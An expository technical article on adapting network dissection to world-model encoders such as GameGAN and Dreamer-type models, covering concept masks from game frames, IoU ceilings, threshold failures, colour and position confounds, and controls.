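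The training method can make redundancy more common. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout on its last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of that layer's units at each training step. Removing any one unit from the trained network then did much less damage to the class that the removal affected most, and network dissection found far fewer units that matched concepts.

Researchers can partly get around this by removing units in groups. Zhou and colleagues removed units from their standard AlexNet one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units reduced accuracy by about 28% and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random units made almost no difference. To test a label such as "enemy" in a similar way, researchers could remove all the units with that label together and compare the effect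 on enemies with the effect of removing the same number of random units.

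## Applying network dissection to a world-model encoder

Network dissection needs only activation maps and labelled images, so its code runs on a world model's convolutional encoder with little change. The images are a bigger problem, because Broden consists of photographs. To test what a unit does, researchers ablate it and look for the effect in predicted frames instead of a classification.

### Replacing Broden's photographs

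An encoder trained only on frames from one game may respond to a photograph of a kitchen in ways that have little to do with how it works during play. The activation threshold makes this worse because it depends on the images used to compute it. Suppose a unit's activations reach at most 4 on game frames but 9 on photographs, and its threshold over Broden is 6. Its label would then describe only activations above 6, which never occur in the game.

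Broden's vocabulary is also a poor fit. It is unlikely to include the objects of a particular game, and a unit labelled "grass" might simply be responding to green. Shrinking the photographs to 64×64 pixels would also erase many of Broden's small objects and parts. These objections are weaker for world models that use a general-purpose encoder already trained on photographs.

Medical imaging has the same problem, and researchers there have replaced the concept list. In *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021) dissected networks trained on chest X-rays. They kept the 0.5% threshold and the 0.04 cutoff but replaced Broden with two collections of labelled X-rays, which covered 14 concepts in total. One collection has boxes around eight kinds of disease, and the other has outlines of diseases, parts of the lungs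 and medical apparatus.

This short list was enough to show differences between networks. A network trained on diagnoses had 65 detectors, while one trained with extra weight on rare diagnoses had 100 but was no better at diagnosis. Khakzar and colleagues also trained networks only to separate healthy X-rays from unhealthy ones. When they corrected for the imbalance between the two groups, the network developed many detectors for pneumonia and for consolidation, where fluid replaces air in the lung. Without the correction, the network developed few detectors, mostly for signs of an enlarged heart.

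So units can match a concept that the training labels never name. This is mildly encouraging for world models, which usually learn without concept labels. But the label "unhealthy" still directs the network towards disease, whereas predicting the next frame doesn't direct a world model towards any particular object.

One part of Khakzar and colleagues' method shouldn't carry over to games. They sum the IoU for a concept only over images that contain it, so a pneumonia unit's score doesn't fall when the unit is active in X-rays without pneumonia. Under the original formula, it would. Their boxes are also rough masks. If a diseased region fills 60% of its box, a unit that marks the region perfectly scores only 0.6.

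If no masks exist, experts can name the units instead. *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) describes this approach for mammograms. It uses network dissection to show the image regions that activate each unit. Someone who knows a game well could do the same with its frames.

### GameGAN and Liu's thesis

The closest precedent for world models is Liu's (2021) MIT master's thesis, *Understanding Vision-based Dynamics Models*, which applied network dissection to models that predict from images how a scene will change. Liu inspected individual neurons in the models' convolutional layers and changed the neurons' outputs to see how this affected the representation. The thesis also extends the method in theory to fully connected layers, which have no grid of positions.

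Liu's abstract gives no labels, scores or measured effects, which are available only in the full text of the thesis. It names GameGAN as an example of a dynamics model but doesn't specify which models Liu dissected, or whether the neurons were in an encoder or in layers that generate the predicted frame. The abstract therefore shows that Liu tried the method on models of this kind, but not that the labels were meaningful.

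GameGAN has convolutional layers of both sorts. Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Simulate Dynamic Environments with GameGAN*, trained it to imitate games from recorded frames and key presses. Torralba is a co-author of this paper too. The model has up to three parts:

- The dynamics engine keeps track of the state of the game. It contains the encoder and an LSTM with a hidden state of 512 numbers.
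- The optional memory module is a grid of vectors, one for each place in the game. The model moves around this grid as the player moves, so it can store what a place looked like and retrieve it when the player returns.
- The rendering engine draws the next frame.

At each step, the encoder *C* turns the current frame $x_t$ into a list $s_t$. A second network *H* combines the action $a_t$, some random numbers $n_t$ and the vector $m_{t-1}$ from memory, and its output rescales the previous hidden state:

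$$s_t = C(x_t), \qquad v_t = h_{t-1} \odot H(a_t, n_t, m_{t-1})$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. The LSTM then calculates its new state from weighted sums of $v_t$ and $s_t$. Everything the dynamics engine gets directly from the current frame therefore passes through the encoder.

In the full model, the rendering engine draws one picture from the memory vector and another from the hidden state, then combines them with two learned masks. Training penalizes differences between the picture drawn from a place's memory when the player was there and one drawn from the same place's memory later. Because ghosts move and walls don't, the model can reduce this penalty by keeping ghosts out of memory. Kim and colleagues found that walls ended up in one picture and ghosts in the other, and they could swap the background without affecting the moving objects. This separates two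 broad groups of objects at the output, but it doesn't show whether any encoder unit responds to walls or ghosts.

Kim and colleagues tested the simulation by training agents inside it and then having them play the real game, a simplified Pac-Man. Agents trained in the full GameGAN averaged 1.13 points, compared with 1.99 for agents trained in a version without the memory module and 3.02 for agents trained in the real game. Scores varied widely within all three groups. The full model sometimes let the player walk through walls, so agents learned to run into walls, which often killed them in the real game. The version without memory almost never let the player through.

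Dissection could help explain this fault. If only the version without memory had units for walls, the full model's encoder would be a plausible cause. If both encoders had such units, the cause would more likely be how the rest of the model uses them. Neither result would be conclusive, because information about walls could also be spread over many units.

### From recorded play to a tested label

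To look for these wall units, a researcher first needs to record frames from play. Kim and colleagues collected theirs from a trained agent that saw the whole maze and acted with a lot of randomness, to get a variety of actions. They extracted 45,000 episodes and trained on 40,000. Episodes outside the training set are better for dissection. The game generates a new maze for each episode, so a few frames from each of several hundred episodes are better than 1,000 frames from ten episodes, which would show only ten mazes. The frames also need the same resizing and colour scaling as in training.

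The choice of player affects the labels, because a concept that rarely appears in the recording can't get a reliable score. An agent that avoids ghosts will produce few frames with a ghost close by, and a random agent may never reach the later parts of a longer game.

The next step is to make the concept masks, and a researcher can do this in several ways:

- **Simulator.** With access to the game's drawing code, the masks can be exact even where one object hides another.
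- **Sprite positions.** Many 2D games build the picture from small fixed images called sprites. Given each sprite's shape and position, a script can stamp the shapes onto an empty mask in the order in which the game draws them.
- **Game memory.** An emulator gives access to a game's working memory, which may hold the coordinates of the player and enemies. A script can draw a box at those coordinates, but the box will include some background. The coordinates may also be one frame ahead of the picture, so the masks need checking against the frames.
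- **Colour.** Kim and colleagues counted a pixel as wall if it was blue. This rule needs no access to the game's code, and it works on predicted frames too, for which there is no simulator state. But it would often fail for ghosts, which turn purple when the player eats a capsule.

The masks must go through the same cropping and shrinking as the frames, or the two won't line up.

The researcher then chooses a layer that still has a spatial grid. In Dreamer-type encoders, such as those in *MuDreamer* (2024) and *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Through Guided Search* (2024), the last such layer has a 4×4 map. GameGAN's encoders stop earlier. The table compares the last convolutional layer in four encoders, with receptive fields and distances calculated from the filter sizes and strides.

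| Encoder | Frame | Activation map | Units | Receptive field | Distance between neighbouring fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber, car racing | 64×64 | 2×2 | 256 | 46×46 pixels | 16 pixels |
| *MuDreamer* | 64×64 | 4×4 | 256 | 46×46 pixels | 16 pixels |
| GameGAN, Doom | 64×64 | 7×7 | 64 | 18×18 pixels | 8 pixels |
| GameGAN, Pac-Man | 84×84 | 8×8 | 64 | 27×27 pixels | 8 pixels |

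Each maze square in the Pac-Man frames is 12 pixels wide, so a value in the last layer depends on an area just over two squares across. A unit there could respond to a corner or a dead end, while a first-layer unit, with a receptive field of 3×3 pixels, could respond to little more than a blue edge. It makes sense to score every convolutional layer, since there is no way to know beforehand which one will contain the best match.

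The right way to enlarge the activation map also depends on the encoder. *MuDreamer*'s encoder pads every layer by one cell on each side, which places the receptive-field centres on an even grid across the frame, so stretching the map over the frame puts the values in the right places. GameGAN's Pac-Man encoder has no padding, so the centre of its leftmost receptive field is 13.5 pixels from the edge, but stretching the map would place it only about 5 pixels in. This 8-pixel error is two thirds of a maze square, enough to move the response to a wall into the corridor beside it.

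Scoring then works as it does for photographs, although the 0.5% threshold may be too strict for walls, which cover much of a Pac-Man frame. In a game, it is easy to recalculate the scores on held-out episodes and repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the encoder. Khakzar and colleagues made a similar comparison for X-rays and found more detectors in the trained networks than in the network that training started from.

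### Comparing predicted frames

The last step is to test whether the units labelled "wall" affect the model's predictions. The researcher runs the model twice from the same starting frame, once normally and once with those units ablated. Both runs should use the same key presses and random numbers, or the ghosts will move differently even if the units have no effect.

Kim and colleagues provide a suitable measure. They wanted to know whether the walls looked the same after the player had gone away and come back, so they compared the wall masks *s* and *ŝ* of the two frames:

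$$d = \frac{\sum |s - \hat{s}|}{\sum s + 1}$$

For an ablation, *s* can come from the normal run and *ŝ* from the altered one. If the normal frame has 1,400 wall pixels and 210 pixels differ, *d* is 0.15. For scale, Kim and colleagues found an average of 1.17 for random pairs of frames from the same episode. Besides using random units as a control, the researcher should count changes in other objects. If ablating the "wall" units damages ghosts just as much, the label describes the units' function poorly.

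A predicted frame can look right even when the prediction is wrong in an important way. For example, the ablation might leave the walls in place but let the player walk through them. A better test for this would be to put the player next to a wall, press the key that moves the player towards it, and count how often the player gets through. An increase after the ablation would mean that the dynamics engine uses these units to determine whether a move is possible.

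How long to maintain the ablation depends on the model. GameGAN encodes each of its own predicted frames to produce the next one, so an encoder unit can affect every step of the run. In Ha and Schmidhuber's model, the encoder affects an imagined run only through its starting state. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DreamerV3's internal representation as depending on both the current frame and a recurrent state from earlier steps. If the researcher ablates a unit only on the last frame before imagination begins, the recurrent state may still encode the object from earlier frames, so the ablation should cover all the frames leading up to that point.

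A unit's average output over positions with no wall would be a more natural replacement value than zero. GameGAN's encoder uses a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero, so the unit's usual output at those positions may be negative.

### Dreamer-type encoders and a driving model

Nobody appears to have published a dissection of a Dreamer-type encoder, though very recent work may be an exception. These encoders are suitable for dissection. The one in *MuDreamer*, for example, has four convolutional layers with 32, 64, 128 and 256 units, and each layer has an activation function.

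Each layer also has layer normalisation, which rescales values using the mean and spread of a group of values from that layer. If the group includes other units, one unit's value can rise just because the others have changed. Ablating a unit before normalisation would then change the others too, so the researcher should record and change values after the activation function.

In normal Dreamer training, the world model keeps learning as the agent plays, so labels from an early version may not fit a later one. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Through Guided Search*, the world model stays fixed while the agent learns, so the encoder's units always give the same output for the same frame. However, a better agent may reach situations that the labelled frames don't include.

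*On the Road to Clarity* (2024) comes closer to network dissection. It examines a world model for driver assistance that, like Ha and Schmidhuber's, combines a variational autoencoder with an LSTM. It visualises feature maps (another name for activation maps) to show how the convolutional layers respond to an image.

Researchers can inspect activation maps without concept masks, and they can find patterns that no list of concepts includes. They could also see roughly where an encoder loses a pedestrian, if the pedestrian is clear in an early layer's maps and missing from a later layer's. But a person has to decide what each map means, usually after seeing only some of the images, whereas dissection scores every unit over the whole set. The driving study is therefore evidence that researchers can inspect such an encoder's activation maps, but not that its units detect particular concepts.

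### Fully connected layers and transformers

*Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* treats only convolutional layers as suitable for dissection, because they preserve spatial information. A unit in a fully connected layer produces one number per frame, so it can't show where anything is. Liu's extension addresses this limit, but it isn't clear from the abstract how.

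A simple approach would be to score whole frames instead of pixels. Each concept would then be a statement that is true or false of a frame, such as "there is a wall directly to the left of the player". ("There is a wall" would be useless, since it is true of nearly every frame.) The IoU would be the number of frames where the unit is active and the concept is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

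The usual threshold doesn't work here because it would count a unit as active in only five of 1,000 frames. If the player is next to a left-hand wall in 400 of those frames, even a unit that is active only when the wall is there would score 5/400, or about 0.013, well below the 0.04 cutoff. The researcher would have to lower the threshold so that the unit counts as active in more frames, perhaps by choosing a separate threshold for each concept.

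The internal code in *MuDreamer* needs no threshold because every entry is either 0 or 1. The code has 32 groups of 32 entries, and exactly one entry in each group is 1. An entry is active in the frames where it is 1, which is one frame in 32 on average. However, the code depends on the recurrent state and a random draw as well as the current frame. A researcher would therefore need to record it during real sequences of play, not on unrelated stills, and repeat the draw to see how much the code varies.

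Vision transformers are an intermediate case. They cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. If we take the same entry from every patch's list and arrange the values by patch position, we get a grid that we can threshold and score like an activation map. But each layer mixes information between patches, even distant ones, so a high value at one patch may depend on something on the other side of the image.

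It also matters which numbers are chosen for labelling. Each transformer block contains a hidden layer with an activation function, but the block's output usually has none. If Godfrey and colleagues are right, entries in the hidden layer are better candidates for single-concept labels than entries in the output, which may be no better than random mixtures.

*DINO-WM* (2024) builds a world model on patch representations from a pre-trained network. The world model doesn't need to reconstruct frames, but a separately trained decoder can turn its predictions into pictures. Also training the predictor on the decoder's error made performance worse. Training a similar decoder for any world model that lacks one would let researchers see the effect of an intervention. But the decoder would be trained only on normal representations, so an odd picture after an intervention might be the decoder's mistake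 rather than the world model's prediction.

### Software for recording and changing activations

Much of this work is routine programming that differs from one world model to the next. Challagundla and colleagues designed their software, WorldModelLens, to avoid rewriting this code for each model. An adapter translates each model into a common form, so the same analysis code runs on all of them. They list adapters for nine models, including three versions of Dreamer, Ha and Schmidhuber's model, and I-JEPA, a vision transformer that predicts representations of missing parts of an image.

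Network dissection isn't among the analyses they list, but the software can already record activation maps and overwrite them. It can also limit the overwriting to a chosen range of steps. A researcher would therefore mainly have to add the masks, thresholds and IoU scores.

WorldModelLens also includes activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run instead of with zero. Suppose a model predicts a frame with 40 ghost pixels from a scene with a ghost, and a frame with none from the same scene without it. The researcher copies the activation maps of the "ghost" units from the first run into the second, and the prediction now has 30 ghost pixels. The score is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

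$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{30 - 0}{40 - 0} = 0.75$$

The software limits this score to between 0 and 1, so a patch that produced 80 ghost pixels would get the same score as one that produced 40. Reports of the score should also include the pixel counts.

So far, Challagundla and colleagues have tested the software in depth only on I-JEPA. They ranked patches by how much attention they receive in the predictor and by how much they contribute to its prediction error, according to a gradient-based method. The two rankings agreed only weakly, and in three of the four layers the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. An attention map is therefore a poor substitute for an intervention, at least in this model.

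Recording every activation is slow but practical for dissection. In provisional measurements on I-JEPA, a step took 203 milliseconds without the software and 1,360 milliseconds with every activation recorded, so 1,000 frames would take about 23 minutes. A more serious limitation is that some adapters rebuild a model's architecture without loading the published weights, so the labels would describe the rebuilt copy's units rather than the published model's.

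## Size, colour and position in simulated 2D scenes

Labels from game frames can be misleading even when a researcher has the published weights and exact masks. The 0.5% threshold and the 0.04 cutoff come from work on photographs, where objects may be large and vary in colour, position and surroundings. In a simple game, the ball may occupy only four pixels of the frame, always be white and always be near the same wall. Many of the errors follow from arithmetic alone, so they would affect any encoder.

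### How area limits the score

The ceiling on IoU that helped explain low scores on photographs has a stronger effect in games. If a concept covers a share *p* of all pixels and the unit's masks cover a share *q*, the ceiling is the smaller share divided by the larger. A share of 0.5% is an average of 20.48 pixels per 64×64 frame over the labelled image set.

| Concept | Average pixels per frame | Highest possible IoU |
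|---|---|---|
| 2×2 ball in every frame | 4 | 0.195 |
| 12-pixel enemy in every frame | 12 | 0.59 |
| 8×8 box in every frame | 64 | 0.32 |
| Floor eight rows deep | 512 | 0.04 |
| Background filling 90% of the frame | 3,686 | 0.006 |

A concept that covers at least 12.5% of the pixels cannot exceed the 0.04 cutoff, so walls and backgrounds go unlabelled however well a unit responds to them. If walls cover 1,400 of the 7,056 pixels in a Pac-Man frame, for example, their maximum score is 0.025. Very small or rare concepts can also miss the cutoff. A concept must average more than 0.82 pixels per frame to exceed it, so a 2×2 ball has to appear in over a fifth of the frames.

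The ceiling also changes what a given score means. One AlexNet unit on MIT CSAIL's results pages is labelled "car" with an IoU of 0.19, which would be almost the best possible score for the 2×2 ball. This is easy to check with the code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released, because its results file lists the number of concept pixels, active pixels and shared pixels for each unit's best match in each category.

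Dividing each score by its ceiling would make small objects easier to compare, but it would mislead for large ones. A mask covering a random 0.5% of the pixels would score 0.0050 for the background in the table, which is 90% of the maximum. The researcher could instead lower the activation threshold until the unit's masks cover as much area as the concept. This raises the ceiling to 1, but it also raises a random mask's score to *p*/(2 − *p*). For a concept that fills half the frame, that score is 0.33, so a random mask would pass the 0.04 cutoff.

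Another option is to divide walls into smaller concepts, such as corners and ends. These may also be closer to what units respond to, since a corner looks different from its surroundings and the middle of a flat wall often doesn't.

Some software can also discard small concepts or regions. A later version of the dissection code can choose the threshold by the ratio of mutual information to joint entropy, as in *GAN Dissection*. In this mode, it sets the ratio to zero for any concept covering less than 0.1% of the pixels, because the samples would be too small to trust. A 2×2 ball covers 0.098% of a 64×64 frame, so no unit could get the label "ball" in this mode. BioExp, a separate library that thresholds activation maps, has a clean-up function that by default keeps only the largest connected region and any others of more than 80 pixels. If a unit correctly marked two 12-pixel enemies, this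 function would delete one of them.

### Small objects on coarse maps

The ceiling is calculated as if a mask could have any shape, but a late layer's activation map may have only a few cells. In a 4×4 map stretched over a 64×64 frame, each cell covers 16×16 = 256 pixels. If one cell is active and the 4-pixel ball is inside it, the IoU for that frame is 4/256, or about 0.016. This is well below the cutoff, even though the active cell locates the ball as precisely as the map allows.

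Network dissection interpolates between cells, so an active cell doesn't have to produce a 256-pixel block. Suppose one cell has the value *a* and its neighbours are zero. At a distance of *dx* pixels across and *dy* pixels down from the cell's centre, the enlarged map has the value

$$S = a\left(1 - \frac{|dx|}{16}\right)\left(1 - \frac{|dy|}{16}\right)$$

for distances of up to 16 pixels. If the threshold is half of *a*, the mask contains 164 pixels. If it is 90% of *a*, the mask contains only the four pixels at the centre, and a ball exactly there would score 1.

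But the ball is rarely exactly there. An interpolated value never exceeds the largest of the cell values around it, so every active region includes the area around some cell's centre. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in the 256-pixel square, a smaller mask misses it more often, and the fraction of active pixels that show the ball stays at about 4/256. The score over many frames is therefore at most 0.016. It can be higher if the ball tends to be near a cell's centre, or if the unit responds most strongly when the ball is there.

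The threshold also limits how many frames can contain active pixels. Over 1,000 frames, a 4×4 map produces 16,000 values, of which only 80 exceed the threshold, so the unit is inactive in at least 920 frames. If the ball is in all 1,000, the unit can mark it in at most 8% of them, and its IoU can't exceed 0.08 even with perfect masks.

| Activation map | Values above the threshold, per frame on average | Highest IoU for an object of constant size in every frame |
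|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 5.12 | No extra limit |
| 16×16 | 1.28 | No extra limit |
| 8×8 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 4×4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2×2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last row applies to the fourth layer of Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder. With the standard settings, no unit in that layer can count as a detector for something that appears in every frame at about the same size, as the player's car presumably does. Finding no car detector in this layer would therefore not show whether its units respond to the car.

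A researcher can avoid much of this by scoring on the map's own grid. They shrink the concept mask to that grid instead of enlarging the activation map, and mark each cell that contains part of the ball. With one marked cell out of 16, they would count the unit's top 6.25% of values as active, and a perfect unit would score 1. A random unit would score about 0.03, so the cutoff would have to be much higher than 0.04. The label would also be weaker, meaning only that the unit responds to a ball somewhere in the cell.

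### Thresholds that fall to zero

On fine maps, the problem is instead that a ReLU unit's threshold falls to zero if the unit is active at fewer than 0.5% of positions.

A good ball detector can easily be this selective. Suppose a unit with a 16×16 map is active only at the position nearest the ball in each frame, which is 1/256, or 0.39%, of positions. Under Bau and colleagues' published "at or above" rule, every pixel of every frame counts as active. The unit then scores 0.001 for "ball" and 0.90 for a background that fills 90% of the frame, so it gets the label "background".

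A dead unit, which outputs zero for every frame, gets the same label and score. These cases are easy to recognise because a mask of the intended size can't score more than 0.006 for this background, so a score of 0.90 means the threshold has failed.

Unlike the published formula, the released code counts a pixel as active only if its value is strictly above the threshold, so a dead unit gets an empty mask and no label. Under this rule, the ball detector's mask contains every pixel with a positive interpolated value. Interpolation spreads its single active cell over 8×8 pixels, which gives an IoU of 4/64, or about 0.06. That score is low for a precise detector, but it passes the cutoff and the label is correct.

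Bau and colleagues' code also treats "background" as the absence of a label and never scores it. The false label can therefore arise only if someone adds background as a separate concept, as a researcher working on a game might well do. Without that concept, the published rule would give a dead unit the label of whatever covered the most pixels, such as "wall" or the colour "black". The scoring file's default share is 1%, not 0.5%, so anyone who runs it directly should set the share explicitly. Later dissection code also uses the strict comparison. Other implementations may follow the paper, so the comparison line is worth checking before trusting any large-area label.

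The strict rule can fail too, because simple games repeat identical pixels. A first-layer unit gives the same value at every position where its filter covers plain grass. If this is the unit's highest value and plain grass fills 40% of the frame, the threshold equals that value and no activation exceeds it. The strict rule then gives a perfect grass unit an empty mask, whereas the published rule marks all the grass.

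For ReLU units, the researcher can handle both cases by counting a pixel as active only if its value is at or above the threshold and greater than zero. The share of active pixels can then be far from 0.5%, so the researcher should report it alongside the label.

Encoders without ReLU mostly avoid thresholds of exactly zero, but rarely active units are still a problem. GameGAN's leaky ReLU gives inactive positions different negative values, so a rarely active unit would have a negative threshold, and its mask would include positions where it was merely less inactive than elsewhere. A nearly dead unit would still get a full-sized mask, based on tiny differences that may not matter to the rest of the network.

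### Colour, position and objects that appear together

Even when the threshold works, a unit's activations can overlap well with the wrong concept. Scores could distinguish the "enemy" unit that was mostly active on red pixels from a "red" unit, because some red things weren't enemies. But if every enemy is red and nothing else is, the two concepts have identical masks, so every unit scores the same on both. Whether the label is "enemy" or "red" then depends on the order in which the software sorts the categories.

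Colour-based masks make this worse. Kim and colleagues treat blue pixels as walls, which works for measuring whether walls have changed, but masks made this way can't distinguish a unit that responds to walls from one that responds to blue.

Simple colours also make it easy for an untrained network to look as if it has learned something. On a patch of plain colour, a first-layer filter's output before ReLU is

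$$b + W_R R + W_G G + W_B B$$

where *R*, *G* and *B* are the patch's colour values and each *W* is the sum of the filter's weights for that colour channel. With random weights, one of the game's colours still produces the highest value. If only coins have that colour and they are large enough to fill the filter, the unit can match "coin" without any training, unless some edge in the frame excites it more.

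Position can produce a false match with no response to the object at all. Take a paddle two pixels wide and eight tall that slides up and down one side of a 64×64 frame and spends equal time at each height. Now take a unit that always marks the same 2×10 block in the middle of the paddle's track. The paddle covers any given row of that block 14% of the time, so on average the two share 2.8 pixels:

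$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{2.8}{20 + 16 - 2.8} \approx 0.085$$

This score is more than twice the cutoff and almost 40 times that of a randomly placed mask of the same size, but the unit's output never changes when the paddle moves.

A convolutional unit can prefer one position even though it applies the same filter everywhere. Fixed scenery, such as a border or a score display, can mark a position. Padding can too, because it surrounds the frame with zeros that affect only values whose receptive fields reach past the edge. In late layers, most receptive fields are large enough to do so.

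Objects that always appear together are just as hard to separate. If enemies always leave a white trail, a unit that responds to trails could get the label "enemy", especially on a coarse map where one cell covers both. Recording more ordinary play doesn't help, because every new frame repeats the same association.

### The CoinRun agent

A 2020 study of an agent that plays CoinRun shows several of these problems in a trained network. CoinRun is a side-scrolling game in which the player avoids enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin. A program generates each level at random from a small set of sprites. The agent's convolutional network takes one 64×64 frame, chooses an action and estimates the chance of reaching the coin, discounted for delay. The network learned from reward and doesn't predict future frames, so it is not a world model.

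The researchers estimated how much each activation in a layer raised or lowered the predicted chance of success. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which summarises many channels as a few weighted combinations, and labelled the combinations by hand from example frames. This isn't network dissection either, but most of the combinations were close to single units, so the results are relevant to unit labels.

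The third of the network's five convolutional layers had features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies, along with ends of platforms and corners of boxes. The earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorised colour patterns, which the network used to identify the game's few sprites. Relying on these patterns can cause errors. At one point, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, and the predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one step, as if the shape were a coin. At another, the player's grey-blue character crouched against a mottled background, and the network apparently misidentified it as a buzzsaw.

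The coin feature also detected different things in different parts of the frame. The player is always in the centre, and coins never appear in the left half. The game shows the player's velocity as two shaded squares in the top left corner, and the coin feature responded strongly to one of these squares when it was white. Network dissection would count that response as a false alarm for "coin", and no label would explain it unless the squares were on the concept list.

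The study's main experiment varied the number of training levels. The researchers trained two networks for each number of levels, and two of the researchers independently judged whether each network's eight features were interpretable. The table shows averages of their published figures.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range over networks and judges |
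|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, including those with few interpretable features. A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level takes, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. From such results, the researchers proposed a diversity hypothesis, under which a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as whole objects, when its training data varies enough at that level, and rarely does otherwise. CoinRun randomises where objects are but not what they look like, which would explain why the clearest features were for objects.

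The trend is large, but the judgements behind it are unreliable. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge found 53% of the features interpretable and the other found 9%. The judges could sometimes guess the number of training levels from how the predictions behaved, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. The researchers call these results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

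The trend also might not carry over to a world model. The agent can ignore the background when it doesn't affect success, but an encoder trained to reconstruct frames can't, because the background makes up most of the error. The encoder might therefore develop background units however many levels it is trained on. The experiment would be easy to repeat by training copies of a world model on different numbers of levels and counting the detectors in each, with thresholds suited to the objects' sizes. Varying the labelled frames instead would show only how well existing units generalise.

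### Controls for a game encoder

A researcher can test whether a unit follows colour or the object by changing one and keeping the other. A unit whose average output is 8 on red enemies, 7 on red hearts and 1 on blue enemies mainly follows colour. The response to blue enemies might also be weak because the encoder never saw one in training, so it is better to use colours the game already contains and to give the enemy's old colour to something else in the same test. CoinRun's player appears in beige, blue and green, so ordinary frames already provide a partial test for that sprite.

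Moving a sprite tests position in the same way, but the result can depend on the step size. In Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder, a 2×2 ball fits completely inside four of the first layer's receptive fields if it starts on an even row and column, but inside only one if both are odd. A unit might therefore respond well at some positions and poorly one pixel away. Moving the ball only in steps of 16 pixels would hide this, because the strides of all four layers divide evenly into 16.

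Two other checks need no new frames. In the first, the researcher scores each unit's masks against concept masks from randomly chosen frames of other episodes. This keeps the usual positions but breaks any link with the current frame. The false paddle unit would still score 0.085, which would show that its score doesn't depend on where the paddle is in the current frame. In the second, the researcher scores the raw red, green and blue channels, and their inverses, in place of units. If the red channel matches "enemy" as well as the best unit does, the label is no evidence that the encoder has learned anything about enemies beyond their colour. The researcher should first average the channels down to the size of the unit's activation map, since their higher resolution would otherwise give them an unfair advantage.

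Few of these controls have a track record on any network.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Recolour a sprite | The unit follows colour | Mu and Andreas coloured the water in a photograph blue |
| Move a sprite | The unit follows position | None known |
| Remove a sprite | The unit follows its surroundings | The CoinRun researchers made buzzsaws invisible, but measured the agent's failures |
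| Dissect an untrained encoder | The architecture and the colours are enough | La Rosa and colleagues used untrained image classifiers |
| Use raw colour channels as units | Colour alone is enough | None known |
| Swap masks between episodes | Usual position is enough | None known |

Bau and colleagues also dissected an untrained AlexNet. No published work appears to apply any of these controls to unit labels in a world-model encoder, although the full text of Liu's thesis might include one. The untrained encoder and the raw colour channels should come first, because they require almost no extra work and because simple colours make false matches more likely in games than in photographs.

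### What exact masks and controlled changes offer

Simulators make small objects easier to handle because they can provide exact masks. Precision matters more as objects shrink. If an annotator's outline of a 20×20 object is one pixel too far to the left, a perfect unit still scores 0.90, but the same error on a 2×2 ball reduces the score to 0.33. A game's drawing code can label thousands of such balls without errors of this size, which people could hardly do by hand.

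The larger advantage is control over the scene. With photographs, a researcher has to hope that the collection includes snow without mountains or a bed outside a bedroom. A simulator can draw the same frame *x* twice, once with an object and once without it, and compare the activation maps:

$$\Delta_k(i,j) = A_k(x_{\text{with}})(i,j) - A_k(x_{\text{without}})(i,j)$$

If two frames are identical except that only one contains the object, the object must have caused any difference in the unit's output. This comparison needs no activation threshold and has no area ceiling, so it works for a four-pixel ball as well as for a wall. It also detects units that become less active when an object appears, which network dissection can't do because it uses only high activations. Repeating the comparison with other objects of the same size and colour would show how specific the response is.

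The CoinRun study shows that changing a simulated scene can be useful even when measuring behaviour. The researchers edited the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw feature's influence on the next layer. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. For comparison, the researchers left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, which would not have been possible with a collection of photographs. Buzzsaws then caused failures on 32.20% of levels. The edit therefore produced only about 39% of the increase that complete blindness to buzzsaws would, so the agent must have had other ways of detecting them.

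However, researchers can use a simulator to test only the explanations they think of. A researcher who recolours and moves the enemy but never removes its white trail could still mistake a unit that responds to the trail for one that responds to the enemy. Results from a game with a dozen sprites are also weak evidence about encoders trained on camera images, where objects vary in far more ways and exact masks are rarely available.

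## Motion, hidden state and information spread across units

A simulator can supply an exact mask for anything it draws, but a world model also has to track things that no single frame shows. To predict the next frame of Pong, it needs the ball's velocity. In other games, it may need to represent that two objects are about to collide, or that a ghost is still behind a wall. A mask of one frame marks only the pixels of visible objects, so it can't record where an object came from, where it is going, or that it is hidden.

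### Two frames with the same mask

Suppose the ball is in the middle of the screen in two frames, moving left in one and right in the other. If the rest of the scene is also the same, the frames are identical and so are their masks. An encoder that takes one frame at a time, like Ha and Schmidhuber's, produces the same activation maps for both, so none of its units can respond to direction. Their model has to work out velocity later, in its recurrent network. (Sprites sometimes give the direction away, for example if an enemy always faces the way it walks.)

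Some encoders take several recent frames at once, stacked as extra input channels, and some recurrent networks keep a spatial grid. Their units can respond to the direction of motion, but masks from single frames won't show this. For example, a ball might cover 40 pixels in each of 1,000 frames and move right in half of them. Unit A is active only on the ball, and only when it moves right, which is 20,000 pixels, or just under 0.5% of the total. Unit B responds to the ball equally in both directions. After thresholding, it is active on 20,480 pixels, all on the ball.

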